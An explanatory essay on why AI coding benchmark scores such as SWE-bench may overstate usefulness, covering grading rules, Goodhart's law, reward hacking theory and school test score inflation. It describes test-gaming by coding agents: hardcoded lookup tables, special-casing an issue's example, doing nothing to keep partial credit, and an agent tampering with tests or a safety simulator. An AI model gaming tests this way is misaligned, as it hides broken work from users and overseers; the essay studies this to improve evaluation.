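# Benchmark gaming and teaching to the test: why high scores on coding tests may not reflect general usefulness

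## What is a coding benchmark, and what does its score count?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Usually a system writes code for each task, automated tests check the code, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which the tests pass. That percentage is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, which is how much the system would help someone who develops software. A score can rise without a matching rise in usefulness, and benchmark gaming means raising it by methods that have this result. Teaching to the test, a phrase from schools, means preparing a system for the particular kind of question a test contains, with little regard for what the test leaves out.

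People use these scores to make decisions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Following one task from start to finish helps show what that 70% counts.

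### One task, from issue to verdict

SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks behind the director's number, takes its tasks from the everyday records of software projects. A project keeps its code in a repository, a folder with a history of every change. On GitHub, a website that hosts public repositories, anyone can file an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. Someone with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it. The change is written as a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. A careful contributor also includes unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and check the result.

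In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each contributor's fix and kept only the pull requests where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

One of them comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives it as an example of a good task. The issue describes a bug in which `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The AI system receives the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task. In 2023, a model received a selection of files and wrote its patch in a single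 response. Current systems are mostly coding agents, language models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, so they can look for the bug and try out a fix before they submit a patch.

A program does the grading. It restores the old code, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the problem has gone away. For `kernS`, the one new line checks that the function returns 2x/(x−1) for the text in the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and after the human fix, check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a codebase of roughly 400,000.

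### From tests to a percentage

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. Give each test the value 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the result for a task with m tests is the product

r = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

so one failure among 52 tests makes the whole task a zero. The benchmark score is then 100 times the number of resolved tasks, divided by the number of all tasks. On a set of 500, each task is worth 0.2 points, and 350 resolved tasks make 70%.

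This rule discards a lot of information. Jimenez and colleagues sort unsuccessful patches into five kinds, including those that fix the reported bug but break something else, those that don't change any test results, and those that leave the code worse than before. All five kinds count as zero. A five-line fix and a full day's work also count the same if both pass. This mattered little when the benchmark came out, because the best model they ran, Claude 2, resolved 45 tasks, or 1.96% of the total.

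The percentage also depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test: its prompts, tools, permissions and the machine it works on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset with an early harness that only looked up relevant files, and 28.3% with a more elaborate one. Results also vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so an average over single attempts can hide unreliability that a daily user would notice.

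SWE-bench Verified, the version in the director's slides, exists because many of the original tasks were unfair. For example, one task's tests required a warning message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue. In 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. The developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how badly the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had other serious defects, which eliminated 68.3% of the screened tasks. From the rest, OpenAI built a set of 500 by including as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the others at random. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one.

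The screening focused mostly on whether tests would reject good solutions, though, which the developers rated systematically. They could use a free-text box to mention tests that would accept bad solutions.

Verified scores were a standard part of model launches until OpenAI stopped reporting them and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor, then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Like Verified, SWE-Bench Pro requires that new tests pass and that existing features keep working.

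### The same tests as a reward

Tests can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is typically automatic, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a unit test as its first example. For coding agents, *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives the same rule, with the same two groups of tests. This rule is the product formula above, so the same proxy is used to train models and to grade them.

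Training on this reward raises scores. Xu and colleagues used it to train an open model of 30 billion parameters, and the model's first-try score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 26.0% to 34.6%. The practice tasks came from a separate collection, so it would be wrong to dismiss the gain as memorised answers. But this kind of training favours code that passes the tests even when other code would be more useful, and a benchmark that uses the same rule will not measure the difference.

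When Xu and colleagues gave a model partial credit, rewarding it for the simple share of tests it passed, its performance soon collapsed. Most tests in a typical task are pass-to-pass tests, which succeed before the code is changed. A model can therefore earn most of the reward by leaving the code alone, and it risks losing some by attempting a fix.

### What a pass leaves out

Suppose someone asks for a function that converts ordinary numbers to Roman numerals, and supplies five tests that the programmer can read: 1 should give I, 4 should give IV, 9 should give IX, 40 should give XL, and 1994 should give MCMXCIV. A real converter works down a list of thirteen symbols from M (1,000) and CM (900) to I (1). It writes each symbol as often as its value still fits and subtracts that value every time. Here is a different solution:

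```python
def to_roman(n):
    return {1: "I", 4: "IV", 9: "IX", 40: "XL", 1994: "MCMXCIV"}[n]
```

This lookup table has five entries and passes all five tests, but it crashes on the number 2. Standard Roman numerals run from 1 to 3,999, and the table is right for five of those numbers, about one in 800. A grader that runs only the five tests gives the table and the real converter the same mark. In reinforcement learning, both would earn the same reward, so the reward would not steer a model towards the converter.

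SWE-bench hides its tests, which rules out the crudest version of this trick, but issues often contain the same example that the hidden test uses. A patch for `kernS` that special-cased the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and left the bug in place for other formulas would pass the new line in the test. In a note that OpenAI prints beside this task, a developer gives the tests the best possible rating because they cover all possible solutions. The tests do accept all correct solutions, but that doesn't guarantee that they reject incorrect ones.

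Besides passing the tests, a user wants a patch to behave correctly on other inputs and not to break anything else in the program. Pass-to-pass tests give only partial protection against such breakage. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the tests in the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break code that those files never exercise and still pass.

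Code should also be readable for whoever has to change it next year, and it should follow the project's conventions and use its existing functions. A lookup table with all 3,999 numerals typed out would be correct on every input, but no maintainer would want it. When Jimenez and colleagues read 11 patches written by 2023 models, they found primitive Python, little use of existing libraries or the surrounding codebase, and little attention to the project's style. Many of the human patches, by contrast, improved the structure of the code and prevented future problems. Models have become far more capable since then, but none of this counts toward the score. Jimenez and colleagues warned that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code. Anthropic suggests adding a second grader for quality alongside the unit tests, such as a language model that works from a written list of criteria.

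### How much of the job do the tasks cover?

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. Coding ability, like intelligence and personality, is a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way one measures height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, with two core requirements: scores on tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds that the tasks should represent all the important parts of the ability (content validity) and that the score should predict later performance (predictive validity). A buyer of coding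 tools presumably cares most about predictive validity, which is the harder of these two to establish.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench looks fairly good by comparison, since users of real software wrote its issues and maintainers accepted the reference fixes.

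Verified still covers a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain, who examined it for Epoch AI, report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The gold patches change five lines on average in the first group and 14 in the second. Only three of the 500 tasks were expected to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 496, and the line counts still suggest that most of the tasks are small.

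The tasks also come from few projects. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from five of the twelve projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of the projects are public and well known, so their code was very likely in models' training data, whereas most software engineers work on private code that no model has been trained on.

Much of this narrowness comes from how the benchmark's creators and OpenAI picked the tasks. Requiring a merged pull request with its own tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the human screening then removed issues with vague descriptions, which are a large part of what engineers deal with. Both choices made the grading fairer but the tasks less representative of engineers' work. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues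 in Python repositories on its own. That ability is valuable and would leave people more time for design and new features, but it is much less than Ganhotra's director took the score to mean.

Newer benchmarks test a wider range of work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 programming languages, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3% with partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. But Pigott chose the final tasks because current models did poorly on them, so the lower scores partly reflect that choice.

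## Why does a measure lose value when people aim for it?

A coding score leaves out much of what makes code useful. When people try to raise the score, it can become an even worse measure of usefulness, because some ways of raising it do little to make code more useful. Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy, is the usual name for this tendency of measures to lose their value once people or systems aim for them.

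### From central banks to benchmarks

In the 1970s, central banks picked measures of the money supply as targets because past data linked them to the rest of the economy. The links then weakened. In an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart says he would have expected some weakening after the oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74. He was surprised that the links seemed to break down most for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

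Some evidence supported the joke. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a comparison of several measures of money across developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure had a different relationship to the economy than the other measures did, which suggests that people had responded to the targeting.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Departments under pressure to raise it could wait to record complaints until they had solved them.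 Some also offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. A researcher who studied this practice believed that many of the confessions were false. The number became less accurate, and justice also suffered. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also applied the idea to school achievement tests, where researchers have since collected much better data.

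The most familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the growth of auditing in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. It is punchier than Goodhart's sentence but less careful, because it drops the words "tend to". Taken literally, it would mean that every benchmark stops being a good measure as soon as a company tries to do well on it.

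*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies a more moderate form of the law to AI benchmarks. The correlation between scores and ability weakens when developers train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. How much it weakens depends on the underlying causes.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

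Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without any bad behaviour. Any imperfect proxy reflects both the goal and other things, so selecting for a high score also selects for those other things. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Or suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 500 coding tasks, and every version has exactly a 70% chance of solving each task. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about two points, and the highest of the 20 scores will average nearly 74%. If the company releases the top-scoring version and publishes its score, customers get a model that still solves only about 70% of such tasks.

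In extremal Goodhart, strong selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Passing tests is a fairly good sign of correct code when people write the patches, because hardly anyone submits a lookup table like the one for Roman numerals. A training process that tries millions of patches and keeps whatever passes will eventually find such tables, so the same tests are then applied to a different population of code.

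Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes to raise a measure that was only correlated with the goal. Before anyone trained models specifically for SWE-bench, general programming skill raised both the score and a model's usefulness, so the two rose together. If a developer then trains a model on thousands of small Python bug fixes in the benchmark's format, the score rises partly because the model is familiar with that format, and the model may be no better at designing a database. A buyer who relies on the old correlation will overestimate how much the model has improved.

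The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone else with their own aims. Suppose a buyer wants a useful model and chooses by score. The vendor wants the sale and knows how the buyer chooses, so it has a reason to try several harnesses and publish the best result. Campbell's law falls mostly under this variant. So does the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A coding agent that tampers with its own tests is a more direct case.

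These mechanisms often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one inflated a particular score, but they call for different remedies. Hiding the tests makes an adversary's work harder but does nothing about luck. Luck is the easiest problem to correct, since a buyer who knows roughly how noisy a score is can discount it. *Embedded Agency* suggests doing this for the regressional case with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

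### How far to discount a high score

The discount is simple to calculate in an idealised case. Let a model's score S be the sum of its usefulness U and its test-specific gain G, which covers everything that raises the score without making the model more useful:

S = U + G

Measure all three from their averages, so that S = 20 means 20 points above the average model. Assume that U and G are independent and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The best estimate of usefulness for a given score is then

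E[U | S] = S × var(U) / (var(U) + var(G))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in usefulness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula to describe regressional Goodhart.

Suppose usefulness has a standard deviation of 10 points and test-specific gain has one of 5. Usefulness then accounts for 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 of the variance in scores, so a score 20 points above average predicts 16 points of extra usefulness. The buyer should discount the score a little but can mostly trust it. Now suppose developers start working to raise their benchmark scores, some much harder than others, and the standard deviation of the gain grows to 20. The fraction falls to 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and the same score predicts only 4 points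 of extra usefulness.

Rankings also become less reliable. When two models are five points apart, the higher-scoring one is more useful about 74% of the time in the first situation and 53% of the time in the second, which is barely better than chance.

Benchmark work makes the ranking less reliable because it raises some models' scores more than others. If every developer's benchmark work added 15 points, the ranking would be as informative as before, but the scores would still be inflated, and comparing this year's models with last year's would overstate progress. A leaderboard can therefore be useful for choosing between current models but misleading about how fast the field is improving, or the reverse.

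In this model, a higher score is always evidence of greater usefulness, though the evidence may be weak. Even with a fraction of 0.2, a buyer with no other information should prefer the higher-scoring AI model. This assumes that U and G are independent, which is false if benchmark work takes time and money away from other work.

### When effort moves to what counts

Economists have a standard account of how tasks compete for a worker's effort. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Tying pay closely to the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. An employer who cares about all of them may therefore do better with weak incentives or a fixed wage, even when some tasks are easy to measure. Another solution is to give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people.

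For example, a programmer has ten units of effort a week and spends x of them on making tests pass and the other 10 − x on keeping the code easy to change. The value of the software is x(10 − x), since code is worth nothing if it fails or if nobody can maintain it. The programmer cares about this value but also receives a bonus of b for each unit of x, and therefore maximises x(10 − x) + bx, which gives x = 5 + b/2.

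| Bonus per unit | Effort on passing tests | Effort on maintainability | Value of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As the bonus rises from 0 to 10, the measured output doubles but the value falls to zero. A manager who looks only at test results would think the bonus had worked very well.

Any bonus does harm in this example because total effort is fixed and the programmer starts with the best possible split. A real bonus may also make people work more. If the bonus of 4 led the programmer to put in twelve units, the split would be 8 and 4 and the value would rise to 32. In this theory, whether rewarding a measurable result helps depends on how much extra effort the reward brings in and how much it takes from work that nobody measures.

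Campbell collected several cases of this. Staff at an employment office rushed interviews when they were judged by the number of cases they handled. When they were judged by job placements, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was total weight, and the smallest when it was the number of nails.

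An AI developer also has limited staff time, computing power and training tasks. The usual all-or-nothing reward for passing tests is close to the bottom row of the table, since readable code earns nothing extra. The comparison is imperfect because a model doesn't take pride in its work as the programmer does. It does start this training with habits from human-written code, many of them good, but the reward does nothing to preserve those habits if they get in the way of passing.

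If benchmark work comes at the expense of other work, models with a large test-specific gain will tend to be less useful, and the regression formula needs another term. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out the normal case without assuming independence. The fraction becomes

(var(U) + cov(U, G)) / (var(U) + var(G) + 2 cov(U, G))

where cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Take the earlier standard deviations of 10 for usefulness and 20 for the gain, and let the two have a correlation of −0.6. The covariance is −120 and the fraction is −20/260, or about −0.08. A score 20 points above average now predicts usefulness about 1.5 points *below* average. It takes a large gain and a strong trade-off to get there. With a standard deviation of 5 for the gain, no possible correlation would make the fraction negative.

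### Why perfectly safe proxies are rare

One could try to avoid the problem by finding a proxy that is safe to push as hard as one likes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined what this would require. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy reward can never come with a decrease in the expected true reward. More formally, let a policy be a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model's tendency to write one kind of patch more often than another. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

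proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

so that a switch from A to B improves the proxy and makes things worse. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose a coding agent can do one of three things with a bug report: fix the bug properly, which is worth 10 to the user; special-case the example in the report, which is worth 2; or do nothing, which is worth 0. The tests give 1 point to either patch and 0 for doing nothing. If the agent always does the same thing, there are only three policies, and the tests never score a worse policy above a better one. The proper fix and the special case tie, but ties are allowed, so the proxy is unhackable.

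But language models choose their output probabilistically, so an agent can also mix the three. An agent that fixes half the bugs properly and does nothing about the rest is worth 5 on average and scores 0.5 on the tests. An agent that special-cases every bug is worth 2 and scores 1. The worse agent now scores higher, so the proxy has become hackable even though nobody changed the tests.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost always. Apart from a constant reward, which is the same whatever the agent does, the only unhackable proxies on the full set of policies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often it occurs. If policies are points on a map, each reward is an evenly sloping plane above it. When the planes for the proxy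 and the true reward slope in even slightly different directions, some step on the map goes up on one and down on the other. Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because a small region of the map still has room for a step in any direction. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite, as with the agent that always did the same thing.

This standard is extremely strict as a guide to practice. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. They also note that, as of 2022, people had usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care.

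*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard that is closer to what a buyer would care about. It starts from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour before optimisation, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, training on tests may give a coding model some bad habits without making the tests hackable, as long as the model ends up more useful than before.

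### Rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how performance on the true goal changes as a model is optimised harder against a proxy. Their experiment used language models from the GPT-3 family and is now mainly of historical interest, though later work still builds on it. The usual proxy in this field is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced the human with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

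They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward was close to

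R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The term with α describes the early improvement and the term with β the damage that catches up with it. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers, and the whole gain is gone at around 24 million. The proxy's own score keeps climbing in the meantime, so someone who watched only that score would not notice the peak.

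Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the regression example, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true value, so under those assumptions regressional Goodhart can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

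The models in this experiment were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can. Unit tests also differ from reward models, which are neural networks and might misjudge unfamiliar code. Unit tests miss errors that nobody wrote a check for. The general shape of the formulas could well apply to unit tests, but with different values of α and β.

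*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result, finding that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for true quality.

The newest follow-up asks how much optimisation a proxy can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward grows roughly like

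√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use up. Up to about K = log M, more optimisation brings more true reward. Beyond that point the data has nothing left to give, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best achievable reward when the comparisons were free of errors, and about 95% when many of them were wrong. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

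The growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. If something similar holds for coding tests, a developer who doubles the number of tests probably can't optimise twice as hard.

### What decides whether a proxy stays useful

This research doesn't rule out useful proxies. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise before it fell, and in the first regression example the score kept 80% of its meaning. A tight link between the proxy and the goal clearly helps, as does limiting the pressure to optimize the proxy. Recent formal work finds that the shape of the distributions also matters.

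El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends heavily on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, or how common very large discrepancies are. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. Very large discrepancies hardly ever occur under a normal distribution, which has thin tails. With a heavy tail, they are still rare but can dominate the top of a ranking.

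Suppose 20% of the models on a leaderboard score above 60% through skill, and only 0.1% score above 95% that way. Another 1% have found a flaw in the grading program that gives them full marks. Among models above 60%, 1 in 21 uses the flaw, but among those above 95%, 10 in 11 do. If the models that use the flaw are only average at real work, a buyer who insists on a score above 95% will usually get a worse model than a buyer who picks at random from those above 60%. This is strong Goodhart, and it happens entirely because full marks are easier to reach through the flaw than through skill.

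Majka and El-Mhamdi added a milder category, which they call benign, in which the correlation between the measure and the goal fades among the highest scorers but the goal keeps rising with the measure. This happens with normal distributions when usefulness varies more than the test-specific gain. In the first regression example, the correlation between score and usefulness is 0.89 across all models, but only about 0.58 among models that score at least 20 points above average. These top models are much more useful than the average one, but their exact order is a less reliable indication of usefulness. Launch announcements mostly compare top models with one another, which is where the score is least informative.

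*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the formal results in a rule of thumb: optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, and becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail gets relatively heavier. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The effect of optimisation also depends on how the goal and the discrepancy are related. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large discrepancies tend to come with low values of the goal, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so the tails alone don't determine whether optimisation helps. These theorems also describe what happens as a measure grows without limit, whereas a benchmark score can't exceed 100%.

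Developers can more easily control the amount of optimisation pressure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect proxy does worse than one that acts without any information. But even a proxy with very little information about the true goal can improve on that baseline if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law.

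One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds and then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that made random changes would be unlikely to get any of them accepted. The designer could forbid this trick, but there would be too many others to list in advance.

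The basic version of Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of similar ones. This assumption is too strict for real programming tasks, where a developer who learns that one special-cased patch is bad can recognise others like it. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that specifying a safe goal would still take an enormous amount of information. Their argument concerns agents far more capable than those relevant to a benchmark, and it does not estimate how far people can optimise for today's coding tests before the scores lose their value.

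For a particular benchmark, the answer depends on how much test-specific gain varies between models, how often it is very large, and whether it comes at the expense of useful work. Such quantities have to be measured, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for doing this in real applications. Some of the best data comes from schools, which have tested students under pressure for much longer than AI companies have tested models.

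## What do school exams and other gamed tests show?

Since the 1970s, American states and cities have increasingly used exam results to judge pupils, teachers and schools, putting them under pressure to raise scores. Researchers can estimate how much of a gain reflects better reading or maths by comparing those results with scores on tests that pupils had not prepared for.

### From better lessons to leaked answers

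"Teaching to the test" can mean several practices that affect scores in different ways. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, classifies how teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. Some teach for longer, work harder or find better methods. Their pupils usually learn more, so the higher scores are genuine. Others cheat, for example by giving out the answers. Koretz places reallocation and coaching between these extremes. Reallocation moves lesson time towards tested topics, and coaching drills pupils on narrow features of the test, such as how it presents questions.

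Reallocation can be an improvement if the test emphasises the topics that matter most, but it inflates scores when the neglected topics matter too. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, the test covers five of them, and pupils start out knowing half of each. Their teacher moves time to the tested topics, so pupils reach 80% on those and slip to 30% on the rest. The test score rises from 50 to 80, but knowledge of the whole subject rises only from 50 to 55. The other 25 points of the gain are score inflation, the part of a rise in scores that goes beyond the rise in ability. The pupils do know 80% of the tested topics, but it would be a mistake to assume that they know the other topics equally well.

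Coaching can make even a single answer misleading. One preparation book for the Massachusetts exams suggested that pupils memorise common side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. Pupils who do this can get the right answer without understanding Pythagoras's theorem. In New York, four of five seventh-grade questions on scientific notation asked which of four numbers was the largest. Koretz points out that pupils could pick the number with the largest exponent, and break any tie by the largest coefficient, without knowing what either term means. But a little coaching can make a score more accurate if the test's format is so strange that pupils couldn't otherwise show what they know.

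### Giving pupils a second test

To detect score inflation, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same skills that has few or no consequences for those taking it. Pupils who have become better at maths should do better on any reasonable maths test. If they have mostly become better at the official exam, their gain on the audit test will be smaller or absent. Dividing the gain on the audit test by the gain on the official exam gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement is real. The estimate is rough because the two tests may cover somewhat different material, and pupils may not try as hard when the result doesn't matter to them.

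Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district that they had promised not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice exam, "Test C", until 1986, then switched to a similar one, "Test B". Both give results in school years and tenths of a year, and the national average for a third-grader in spring is 3.7. In 1986, the median school scored 4.25 in maths on Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B, but had risen back to 4.3 by 1990.

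The apparent recovery did not extend to the old exam, Test C. In 1990, the researchers gave it to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, and the median school scored about 3.8, four months lower than in 1986. Adjusting for newer national norms reduced the figure to 3.7. The district was therefore about half a year ahead of the country on the exam it was using, but only average on the one it had dropped. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the median pupil in maths was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In reading, the gap was only four percentile points.

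Pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same design and no stakes. Scores were within two percentile points of the official results, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the gap. The result also suggests that pupils had learned to answer the kind of question in Test B, not just particular questions, and that much of this skill didn't help on Test C.

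*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and relies heavily on this study, whose district and tests are unnamed. That is a fair complaint about a single study, because outsiders can't check the details. Koretz and colleagues explain that many districts refused to take part because of the political risk, and one withdrew weeks before the testing. But later studies of named places found similar gaps.

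In the early 1990s, Kentucky law required the state's new exam to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for their schools. Koretz reports that fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state exam but not at all on NAEP. In maths, the gains after three years were about four times as large on the state exam as on NAEP. The state exam relied mostly on written answers and practical tasks instead of multiple choice, so a more realistic format was not enough to prevent score inflation.

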